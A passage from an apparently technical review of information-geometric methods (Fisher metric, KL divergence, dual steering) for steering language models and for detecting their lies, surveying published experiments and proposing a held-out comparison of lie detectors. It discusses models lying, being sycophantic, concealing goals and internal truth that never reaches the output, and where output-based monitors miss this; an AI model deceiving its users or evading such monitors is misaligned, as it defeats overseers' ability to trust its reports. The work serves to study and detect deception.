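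where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t and the average is over texts drawn from P. Suppose both activations make "The" certain, but the next token is "Paris" with probability 0.5 under P and 0.731 under Q, and "London" otherwise. The first token contributes nothing to the divergence and the second contributes 0.12.

For small steps, the metric for a whole reply is similarly the expected sum of the metrics for its tokens. A direction with zero length for the next token can therefore have positive length for the reply. This metric takes more compute, because researchers have to sample many possible replies or settle for a fixed one. A direction still has zero length if it affects none of the replies the model might give.

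### Two kinds of straight line

Park and colleagues describe each output distribution in two coordinate systems. The primal coordinate is the activation λ, and the dual coordinate is the average token vector, φ(λ) = ∇A(λ). In the two-token case, λ is the score of "Yes" and φ is its probability.

A straight line in one system is usually curved in the other, so the two systems give different midpoints. In an invented example with three tokens, the model completes "He is my" and "She is my" as follows:

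| Distribution | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "He is my" | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| After "She is my" | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Midpoint in primal coordinates | 36.3% | 36.3% | 27.4% |
| Midpoint in dual coordinates | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The primal midpoint averages the tokens' scores, which favours tokens that are plausible in both contexts. The dual midpoint averages the token vectors, which in this small example equals averaging the probabilities. A real vocabulary has far more tokens than λ has dimensions, so there the dual midpoint matches the average token vector but may not match every probability.

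Park and colleagues found the same pattern in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text to images. An image of a black-and-white dog was much more probable halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in primal coordinates than at either end. Dual interpolation spread the probability over images that matched either description. They conclude that a single flat geometry can't capture both kinds of interpolation. Neither kind of interpolation generally follows the shortest path under the Fisher metric.

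### Why adding a probe to an activation depends on the units

The usual way to steer with a probe is to add a multiple of its weight vector β to the activation λ. Park and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that β and λ are different kinds of mathematical object. The tenfold rescaling described earlier shows why the difference matters.

Suppose λ = (1, 1) and β = (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 2). After the rescaling, λ becomes (10, 1) and β becomes (0.1, 1), so their sum is (10.1, 2), or (1.01, 2) in the original units. Adding the two vectors now gives a different activation, although the probe's scores are unchanged.

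Token vectors rescale in the same way as probe weights, because both produce scores by multiplying activations. The average token vector φ(λ) does too, so adding β to it gives the same result in any units. Park and colleagues call this dual steering:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

They prove that, among all activations with a chosen probe score, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution P_λ minimises KL(P_λ₀‖P_λ), provided a minimum exists. As a function of λ, this divergence equals A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ plus a constant, so its gradient is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum on the hyperplane β·λ = c, the gradient is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) is parallel to β.

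In the three-token example, "father" has the vector (1, 0), "mother" has (0, 1) and "friend" has (0, 0), and the probe has weights (−1, 1). The table shows the midpoints, where steering from "He is my" has made "father" and "mother" equally likely. At its midpoint, Euclidean steering has raised the probability of "friend" from 10% to 27.4%, while dual steering has left it at 10%.

A second part of the theorem is that dual steering also causes the least change to everything unrelated to the target concept. This result requires the output distribution to separate into a choice between paired tokens, such as "father" and "mother", and a distribution over everything else. The probe must also give the correct probability of the concept at every possible activation, which is a demanding condition.

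### Tests of dual steering

The dual coordinates of a large model are hard to invert, so Park and colleagues take many small steps in λ. Each step Δλ solves HΔλ = εβ, where ε is small. When only a few tokens are likely, H may have no inverse. For example, if "father" and "uncle" are the only likely tokens, their covariance contains no information about how to move towards "mother". Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to H makes the equation solvable but brings back some dependence on the units.

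They tested Gemma-3-4B on changes such as "maintain" to "maintains" and English words to French ones, using ordinary web text as context. They also tested MetaCLIP-2 on colours, shapes and photographs. Euclidean and dual steering both reached the target concept, but dual steering preserved the rest of the distribution better. When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from a cat to a dog, Euclidean steering temporarily ranked an image with both animals first, while dual steering moved probability directly from cat images to dog images.

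The advantage depended on the choice of direction. Euclidean steering along the mean shift in activations also kept unrelated changes small for several concepts, though it sometimes changed the ranking of unrelated tokens. The probes did not fully meet the theorem's condition, because activations with the same probe score could give the concept different probabilities. All the tests used the final layer, and none involved truth.

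Dual steering starts from a linear probe and changes how researchers use the probe to alter the model, but the probe still classifies activations in the same way. Some of the probes were mean shifts in dual coordinates instead of in activations, but they also classified activations with a flat boundary.

### Steering at earlier layers

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to intermediate layers. The method carries a final-layer probe back to the earlier layer, which gives q = Jᵀβ, and steers in the direction G⁻¹q. As an invented example, suppose q = (1, 1) and G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. To raise the probe's score by 1, Euclidean steering takes the step (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted KL divergence of 0.625. Steering in the Fisher direction takes the step (0.2, 0.8), with a predicted divergence of 0.4, because it moves more along the coordinate that affects the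 output less.

In GPT-2 Small, G differed from the nearest multiple of the identity matrix by more than 97% at every layer tested, which means that it measures some directions very differently from others at a given point. Wang and colleagues conclude that activation space is strongly non-Euclidean. But if G were the same everywhere, a linear rescaling would make the space Euclidean, as with the Mahalanobis cosine, so evidence of curvature would have to come from how G changes between activations.

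The steering tests covered three kinds of verb ending. For the same change in the target concept, five standard methods caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much unrelated change in GPT-2 Small as the information-geometric method, measured by median KL divergence. The best evidence for the metric itself comes from replacing it with the Euclidean metric and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. This caused 1.3 times as much unrelated change in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers and use an approximation of G. At the deepest layers tested in those models, the difference was not statistically significant.

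Picozzi tried to make four small base models favour true answers over false ones, using one activation change per model learned from four prompts. To limit side effects, Picozzi averaged the Fisher metric over four reference prompts. On eight new prompts, the change increased the average preference for true answers in every model and at every strength tested. Similar changes reduced sycophancy. When Euclidean steering was matched to have the same effect on the original prompts, it altered the predicted text after the reference prompts about three to six times as much as the Fisher-based change did.

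These interventions were weak, though. The strongest targeted a change of 0.2 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a true answer by about 1.22. Picozzi also measured side effects on the same reference prompts used to compute the metric, so the result may overstate how well the method preserves behaviour on other prompts. The interventions targeted the probability of true answers, so their success doesn't show that the method found how the models represent truth.

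### Do Fisher lengths match changes in the output?

For very small steps, the measured and predicted KL divergence should match because of how the metric is defined. Picozzi checked this in 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt, across 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. This shows that the calculation works in real models.

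The approximation gets worse as steps get larger. In a separate test, Picozzi used the metric to predict how much more unrelated change Euclidean steering would cause than Fisher steering. The measured advantage of Fisher steering averaged 92% of the predicted value at the weakest of three steering strengths and 76% at the strongest.

Cavanagh and colleagues tested whether the metric works when a whole word is replaced. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. They compared several distances between versions with the symmetric KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions. The table gives the average rank correlation within each set of versions.

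| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher metric averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length of the straight path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In one message, replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen reply in French. This was the most disruptive of the 50 replacements, and it ranked second by Fisher path length but 32nd by Euclidean distance.

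The high correlations are partly expected, because the path length adds up changes in the same output that the KL divergence compares. Euclidean distance was also at a disadvantage, since single-token replacements are all about equally far apart in embedding space. A path length based on Euclidean distance between the output probabilities reached correlations of 0.81 and 0.86, so most of the improvement came from measuring changes in the output, and only a little from using the Fisher metric.

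Computing the path length also requires running the model at both prompts and at several points between them, while two ordinary runs would give the KL divergence exactly. A faster method would use the metric at the original message to predict the effect of each replacement. On GPT-2-small, its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual effect, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. On Qwen, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.21.

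The results show that the metric changes between prompts. In GPT-2-small, the Fisher length of a replacement was typically about four times as large near the middle of the path as at the ends. Points in the middle don't correspond to real tokens, so the straight path may overestimate the shortest distance. A changing metric doesn't prove that the space is curved, since the metric also changes along the flat two-token line.

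### Do different models agree on these distances?

Picozzi gave 200 sentence openings to ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between every pair of next-token distributions within each model, and tested whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between activations at middle layers and 0.61 at the last layer.

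This is good evidence that the models' predictions have a shared structure, and the comparison works even when models have different vocabularies. We would expect this agreement from models that learned to predict similar text, as Picozzi also argues. But the distances in this test come only from outputs, so two models' distances could match even if the models represent truth differently internally.

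Mabrok's experiments provide less support for an information-geometric view. Mabrok proposes that activations lie on a smooth manifold and defines distance on it with the Fisher metric, but the measurements don't use that metric. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, activations varied locally along at most about 20 to 30 of their 768 to 2,048 dimensions. When Mabrok fitted flat surfaces to small neighbourhoods of activations, only about one part in 100,000 of the variation fell outside those surfaces.

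These findings are consistent with a smooth, low-dimensional manifold, but they describe its ordinary Euclidean shape. They also can't rule out large-scale curvature, because a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

Mabrok also measured the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. The share of cases with a gap below a small threshold grew roughly in proportion to the threshold, as the theory predicted. Many other theories would predict the same, because this happens with any smooth distribution of gaps that has nonzero density at zero.

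## Would information-geometric distances make better lie detectors?

No published experiment seems to have compared Fisher–Rao distance, KL divergence or a pullback metric with linear probes on true and false statements, or on lies. Cavanagh and colleagues tested their distances on messages to a bank's chatbot, Wang and colleagues tested theirs on verb endings, and Picozzi used the Fisher metric to make true answers more likely, not to detect false ones. For now, the evidence is indirect and comes from related experiments and from some algebra that shows which distances could change a detector's decisions.

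### The nearest experiments

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance from class averages as ways to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones. They tested 24 combinations of six models and five datasets. Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in ten combinations, had the lower in eleven and tied in three. The two AUROCs differed by less than 0.03 in all but one combination. The exception was Mistral-7B on questions from the HaluEval benchmark, where Euclidean distance scored 0.704 and Mahalanobis distance 0.545, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped.

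Cho and colleagues tested a detector from earlier work that estimates local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary near a given point. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 across nine models, while a detector based on distance from the class averages scored between 0.78 and 0.94. The second detector had the advantage of labelled training examples, but the result still suggests that local intrinsic dimension alone contains little information about truth.

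*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) is closer to an information-geometric approach, because its probes take account of how the network transforms an activation. Its "centroids" are vectors that summarise the local behaviour of a layer's MLP. In Llama-3.1-8B, mass-mean probes fitted to centroids transferred better to Marks and Tegmark's true/false datasets than probes fitted to activations. However, the centroid probe is still linear, and it may only be a better detector of probability, because both probes had learned to separate likely from unlikely text.

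*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that detecting natural deception requires measures such as curvature, because linear probes give a yes-or-no boundary, follow single directions and need labelled lies. Only the need for labels is a real limitation, since a probe's score, w·h + b, is continuous and its weight vector can combine any number of directions.

### When can a new metric change a verdict?

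Suppose we replace every activation h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights w can keep all its scores if we replace w with M⁻ᵀw, because

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mh) = w·h.

A linear probe can therefore produce the same scores in either coordinate system. Without a penalty on the weights, the training loss depends only on these scores, so the best-fitting probe makes the same decisions in both systems.

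A constant metric G amounts to such a change of coordinates. If G = MᵀM, a step δ has length √(δᵀGδ) = |Mδ|, which is its ordinary length after the change. *A Review on Riemannian Metric Learning* (2025) notes that shortest paths are then straight and that the method reduces to ordinary distance metric learning. If G gives some directions zero length, M has no inverse and the change discards information. This can lower an unpenalised probe's accuracy on its training data but can't raise it.

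In practice, this invariance often fails. A penalty on the weights depends on the coordinates. Even without a penalty, coordinates matter when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Gradient descent then tends towards the separating hyperplane with the widest Euclidean margin, and changing the coordinates changes which hyperplane has the widest margin.

The metric also matters to rules that pick the nearer class average. Under a constant metric G, an activation is closer to the true average μ₁ than to the false average μ₀ when

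(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀGh > constant.

The boundary is flat, with weights G(μ₁ − μ₀), so the metric can tilt the boundary but not bend it.

In an invented example, the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 0.25. Later layers respond only to the first coordinate, so changes in the second have zero length under the Fisher metric.

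| Metric | Weights, up to scale | AUROC for normally distributed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, 1) | 0.915 |
| Fisher | (1, 0) | 0.760 |
| Mahalanobis | (1, 16) | 0.998 |

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to noisy directions, whereas the Fisher metric gives less weight to directions that barely affect the output, and these can be very different directions. If the classes are normally distributed with equal covariances, no other constant metric can beat Mahalanobis distance once there is enough data to estimate the covariance.

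With less data, the Fisher metric might have an advantage because it comes from the model and requires no labels. Estimating a covariance matrix with millions of entries is hard, and whitening with such an estimate made Lee and colleagues' penalised probe much worse. A penalty based on the Fisher metric would discourage a probe from relying on directions that have little effect on the model's output. That could improve transfer, but the probe's boundary would still be flat.

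### The nearer class by KL divergence

Although KL divergence isn't a constant metric, a rule based on it doesn't always give a curved boundary. The boundary's shape depends on the order of the divergence's arguments.

For softmax distributions, the gap formula for KL divergence makes it what mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. Rankin and Wong (2023), in *Bregman-Wasserstein Divergence*, give a form that separates the contributions of the two points. In the notation used here, it is

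KL(P_λ‖P_λ′) = A(λ′) + A*(φ(λ)) − φ(λ)·λ′,

where φ(λ) is again the average token vector and A* is a convex function derived from A. Each of the first two terms depends on only one of the points.

Let c₁ and c₀ be the activations that represent the true and false classes. If we measure the divergence from the example to each class, the term A*(φ(λ)) appears in both divergences and cancels when we subtract:

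KL(P_λ‖P_c₀) − KL(P_λ‖P_c₁) = (c₁ − c₀)·φ(λ) + constant.

The example is closer to the true class when this is positive. The boundary is flat in the dual coordinates φ(λ) but generally curved in λ.

If we measure from each class to the example, A(λ) cancels instead:

KL(P_c₀‖P_λ) − KL(P_c₁‖P_λ) = (φ(c₁) − φ(c₀))·λ + constant.

This is an ordinary linear probe on the final activation. Its weights are the difference between the classes' average token vectors. Choosing different points to represent the classes changes the weights, but the boundary stays flat.

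Park and colleagues are right that the geometry of softmax is not Euclidean, but a detector based on that geometry can still be a linear probe.

### The nearer class by Fisher–Rao distance

The Fisher–Rao distance between two output distributions P and Q falls as Σ_y √(P(y)Q(y)) rises, so P is closer to the true class's distribution C₁ than to the false class's C₀ when

Σ_y √P(y) · (√C₁(y) − √C₀(y)) > 0.

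This boundary is a hyperplane in a space where each token's coordinate is the square root of its probability. Hellinger distance produces the same classifications because its square equals one minus Σ_y √(P(y)Q(y)), as defined in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026).

With only "Yes" and "No" in the vocabulary, all these rules reduce to a threshold on a single number, λ. Suppose one class is centred at λ = 0 and the other at λ = 4.

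| Rule | Threshold on λ | Probability of "Yes" at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence from example to class | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence from class to example | 1.25 | 0.78 |

The rules disagree about examples between 1.25 and 2, but a linear probe could reproduce any of the rules by changing its constant b. With a larger vocabulary, the rules can also rank examples differently. Each rule is still linear in λ, in φ(λ) or in the square roots of the probabilities, so a logistic probe on the same coordinates could learn the distance rule's weights, or weights that fit the labels better.

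### What a pullback metric adds

At an earlier layer, the pullback metric G(h) changes from one activation to another, and this can bend the boundary in a new way. The simplest detector would measure the distance to each class average with the metric at that average. The difference between the two squared distances contains the term

hᵀ(G₀ − G₁)h,

where G₀ and G₁ are the metrics at the false and true averages. The boundary is therefore quadratic unless the metrics are equal. Normal classes with unequal covariances also have a quadratic boundary, but there the matrices describe how each class spreads out. The Fisher matrices describe how the model responds to small changes, which need not match that spread. Quadratic probes fitted to data have so far brought little or no improvement on lies.

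A more thorough detector would measure lengths along a path. Suppose an earlier activation has a single entry h, the final activation is λ = h², and the vocabulary is "Yes" and "No". True statements have h = 1 and false ones have h = −1. Both give λ = 1, so their outputs are identical, and the KL divergence and Fisher–Rao distance between them are zero. But the straight path from h = −1 to h = 1 takes λ from 1 down to 0 and back up to 1. Each half has a Fisher length of 0.48, for a total of 0.96.

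Path length can therefore separate activations that the output distributions do not separate. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that a direction with zero length at one point may have positive length further along a path. In this example, though, a linear probe with a threshold at h = 0 separates the classes just as well.

The output of the remaining layers also depends on earlier tokens, so the same activation can have different metrics in different conversations. The distance between activations from two conversations is therefore undefined until we choose a context. Cavanagh and colleagues avoid this problem by varying a whole message while keeping the text around it fixed, and by comparing only messages of equal length. Picozzi averages the metric over reference prompts, which would also work for a lie detector. But if the detector uses that average for every activation, the metric is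 constant again, and using it amounts to a linear change of coordinates.

A pullback detector would also take far more computation than a linear probe, which needs only one multiplication of vectors per case. Cavanagh and colleagues needed about 1.5 million Jacobian calculations and five GPU-hours for their 10,200 prompts on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and they consider the full calculation infeasible for frontier models. Wang and colleagues use an approximation on models with 8 billion parameters, but it still takes a few hundred partial runs of the model per case.

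### Reasons to expect an improvement

One argument for the Fisher metric is that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the coordinate system used for its activations. If we change the coordinates at one layer and adjust the next layers to compensate, the model produces the same text. This changes the Euclidean distances between activations but not the Fisher distances. When Picozzi applied random changes like this, activation-based measures of agreement between models got steadily worse, while output-based measures stayed the same.

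This invariance would be useful for comparing models, or versions of one model. It matters less for a detector that monitors a single frozen model, whose coordinates never change. Practical versions of the metric also lose some of the invariance, because researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting the metric. In Picozzi's tests, the resulting steering direction stayed the same only if this added matrix changed along with the coordinates, and resetting it to the identity changed the direction substantially.

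*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) makes the more practical argument that Euclidean distance counts differences that don't affect the model's output. If most of those differences are irrelevant details of wording, leaving them out would remove noise from a detector.

The Fisher metric gives little weight to most directions in activation space. Wang and colleagues measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of its size. In GPT-2 Small, this was between 2% and 17% of the activation's dimensions. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2%, or about eight directions out of 4,096. The approximation for these models kept only 50 directions, but eight is far fewer than that. A detector that uses so few directions could learn from fewer labelled lies, provided those directions contain the relevant information.

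### Do curved distances work for personas?

*PersonaManifold* provides the best evidence that a non-Euclidean distance can improve predictions about a model's behaviour. It had three models answer 40 questions as each of about 2,000 characters, averaged the activations for each character, and tested whether distances between these averages predict which of two characters behaves more like a third. Random guessing would be right half the time.

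| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Isomap, based on paths between neighbouring characters | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Geodesic, with local rescaling along the path | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The geodesic distance beats Euclidean distance by 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Mahalanobis distance, a single linear rescaling, accounts for 2.2 to 2.4 of those points. The researchers attribute another 1.2 to 1.5 points to following paths through the data, and the remaining 1.6 to 2.4 to combining those paths with local rescaling.

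It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from paths and how much from rescaling, because Isomap adds the paths but drops the rescaling. Isomap gains 3.5 to 3.7 points over Euclidean distance. But a version of the researchers' method that keeps its paths and measures each step with Euclidean distance reaches only 63.8% accuracy on Llama, a gain of 1.7 points. Depending on the comparison, paths contribute either more than rescaling or much less.

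The gain was largest where the geodesic was much longer than the straight line. It was 11 to 12 points in the quarter of cases with the highest ratio of geodesic to straight-line length, and 1 to 1.5 points in the quarter with the lowest. The gain remained when the researchers judged behaviour only by multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't depend on how they compared free text. But the best distance was still wrong about a third of the time, even though the less similar character was always at least three times as far away in behaviour.

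Al Zami and colleagues describe a deception monitor built from the difference between eight deceptive and seven honest personas. A curved distance from the honest personas might improve this monitor. But *PersonaManifold* takes its metric from how neighbouring activations vary, not from the model's outputs, so it doesn't test information geometry. It also compares only distances that use no behavioural labels. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can learn its own rescaling, so it may already get much of the benefit of a curved distance.

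### When the truth does not reach the output

The Fisher metric gives little weight to directions that barely affect the output, which could be a serious weakness in a lie detector. When a model lies, its output hides what it represents as true. If the internal difference between a lie and an honest reply has little effect on the next token, the metric will treat the two as close together. Al Zami and colleagues found 190 replies with the same text, "I do not know the answer", of which some were lies and others were honest.

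Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals gives some evidence that this can happen. A linear probe recovered the secret bit perfectly, but steering along its direction by up to 8.6% of the typical activation length didn't consistently change the model's answers. Larger steps had only a modest effect. In the small-step test, the model never told rivals the truth even before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. Jayabahu also counted answers, which can stay the same while their probabilities shift, so the results don't establish that the direction has a short Fisher length.

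*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap without any lying. It compares a linear probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer from the same run, on questions about which of two things causes the other, and finds that models can represent the correct causal direction internally but fail to express it in their answers. By contrast, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its subtitle. If that holds for ordinary questions, a metric based on outputs would lose little there, but the result may not extend to lies.

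One reply is that some trace of the truth usually does reach the output. Picozzi cites work showing that different inputs almost always lead to different internal states, and that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from the next-token probabilities. But that trace may add very little to the Fisher–Rao distance. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of one in ten thousand when it lies, and one in a million when it is honestly mistaken. The log-probabilities differ by 4.6, which a linear probe on log-probabilities could easily use. If nothing else differs, the Fisher–Rao distance is only about 0.018, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary shift in the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 73%.

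A better reply is that the truth may affect later tokens. A model that has lied about one fact may contradict itself two sentences later, and a metric computed over the whole output would include that effect. *MTRE* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, measured the divergence between outputs for hallucinated and accurate answers. When the models assessed their own answers, this divergence peaked much later in the output than in simple classification tasks. A metric limited to the first token would miss most of a difference like this.

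Researchers could also choose the later tokens themselves by adding a follow-up question. Al Zami and colleagues use a lie-detection competition with ten held-out datasets as an external test. The winner of the competition's track with access to model internals relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Asking the model can therefore make information about lying available, even if the original reply conceals it.

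However, if a follow-up question makes the model's output reveal the lie, researchers can usually read the answer's probabilities directly, without computing any distances. If the model also lies in response to every follow-up question, a metric based on those answers may be no better than one based on the original answer. The pullback metric would be most useful when the truth shifts many outputs slightly but no single answer reveals it.

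### A geometric detector that failed to transfer

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) introduces GeoReason, a geometric detector for finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. GeoReason averages the final-layer activations in each step and treats the averages as a path. The path should be smooth while the reasoning is correct and veer off suddenly at a mistake.

GeoReason has two versions. The "teacher" scores a trace using that trace's own labels. It averages the steps labeled correct, then measures each step's position relative to that average, as well as the step's speed, acceleration and change of direction. The "student" is a neural network trained to reproduce the teacher's scores from activations alone, so only the student could work as a real detector.

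| AUROC for detecting incorrect steps | Teacher | Student | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.678 |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.913 |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.786 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.900 |
| Tested on a different model | 0.901–0.917 | 0.334–0.585 | Not reported |
| Tested on a dataset left out of training | 0.592–0.913 | 0.513–0.625 | Not reported |

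The student beat the linear probe on familiar data but scored near or below chance on new models and datasets. Its failure on new models isn't surprising, because different models use unrelated coordinates, and a linear probe on raw activations would face the same problem. The failure on new datasets is more relevant to lie detection. Those tests didn't include a linear probe, so we can't tell whether the geometric approach transferred worse than a linear one.

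The teacher's use of labels can create an apparent signal where none exists. Its success is therefore not enough to support Alvarez and Baheri's conclusion that a geometric signal transfers and the student fails to learn it. Each correct step helps determine the average of the correct steps, so it tends to lie closer to that average than an incorrect step does. With four correct steps and random activations, the expected squared distances for correct and incorrect steps are in the ratio 0.75 to 1.25. For independent normal noise in 16 dimensions, the number GeoReason uses, this effect alone would give an AUROC of about 0.84.

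GeoReason's geometry is also simpler than the word "transport" suggests. Its theory scores a step by the transport cost to the cloud of correct steps, which Alvarez and Baheri prove is a squared distance from the cloud's average, plus a constant. The metric is fixed, so GeoReason's results don't test a pullback metric either. They mainly show that a detector can beat a linear probe on familiar data and still be useless on other data.

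Distance-based detectors may have particular trouble with new topics. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025) finds that geometric statistics vary much more between subjects than between hallucinated and accurate answers. A threshold set on one subject could misclassify many answers in another.

### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would give every detector the same activations, labelled examples and opportunity for tuning. The examples should be lies and honest replies written by one model, with its beliefs established separately, as in the MASK benchmark. The lies could include fabrications, sycophantic answers, denials of knowledge, concealed goals and role-play. The honest replies should include mistakes, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising false statements.

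Researchers would train detectors on four kinds of lie and test them on the fifth, holding out each kind in turn. Every training set should contain both honest and deceptive contexts, since a detector trained only on honest ones can't distinguish truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. Researchers should choose the layer, the penalty and any additions to the Fisher metric using only the four training kinds. They would then freeze each detector, including its threshold, and record its AUROC and how many new lies it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate.

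The four main detectors would be a well-tuned linear probe, a Mahalanobis centroid rule, a kernel classifier based on Euclidean distance, and the same classifier using pullback-Fisher path lengths instead. A few variants would help explain any difference in their results.

| Comparison | What a consistent gain on new lies would suggest |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis against Euclidean centroids | Rescaling by the data's variation helps |
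| Linear probe with an averaged Fisher penalty against one with an ordinary penalty | The model's outputs provide a better fixed metric |
| Euclidean kernel against linear probe | The boundary needs to bend |
| Pullback-Fisher kernel against a kernel with the averaged Fisher metric | Changes in the metric between activations are useful |
| Pullback-Fisher kernel against Fisher–Rao distance between outputs | Paths through activation space add information |

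To limit computation, each kernel classifier could use distances from 20 reference activations instead of comparing every pair of replies. For 2,000 replies and six points along each path, this requires 240,000 Jacobian calculations, which would take under an hour at the rate Cavanagh and colleagues achieved on their small model. Longer replies and larger models would take more time. The researchers would also have to choose a single context for each path, such as that of the reply they are testing.

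The upper-bound probe from *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained on half of the held-out lies and tested on the other half, would be a useful reference. If it succeeds where the frozen linear probe fails, the activations contain a readable signal that the other detectors could have detected. If it also fails, a poor result would be only weak evidence against the Fisher metric, because the activations may not contain the signal.

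Before running the full comparison, researchers could check with little effort whether Fisher distance is insensitive to the difference between lies and honest replies. They would measure the Fisher length of the mean shift between the two for the next token, the whole reply, and the answers to follow-up questions, and compare each length with that of typical differences between two honest replies. If the mean shift is much shorter on all three measures but a linear probe still detects the lies, a detector based on Fisher distance will probably miss them.

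Five kinds of lie are a small sample, and the performance of earlier probes has varied widely across them. A gain on one or two kinds in a single model could easily be due to chance, so the comparison would need several models, including some trained to keep lying when questioned.
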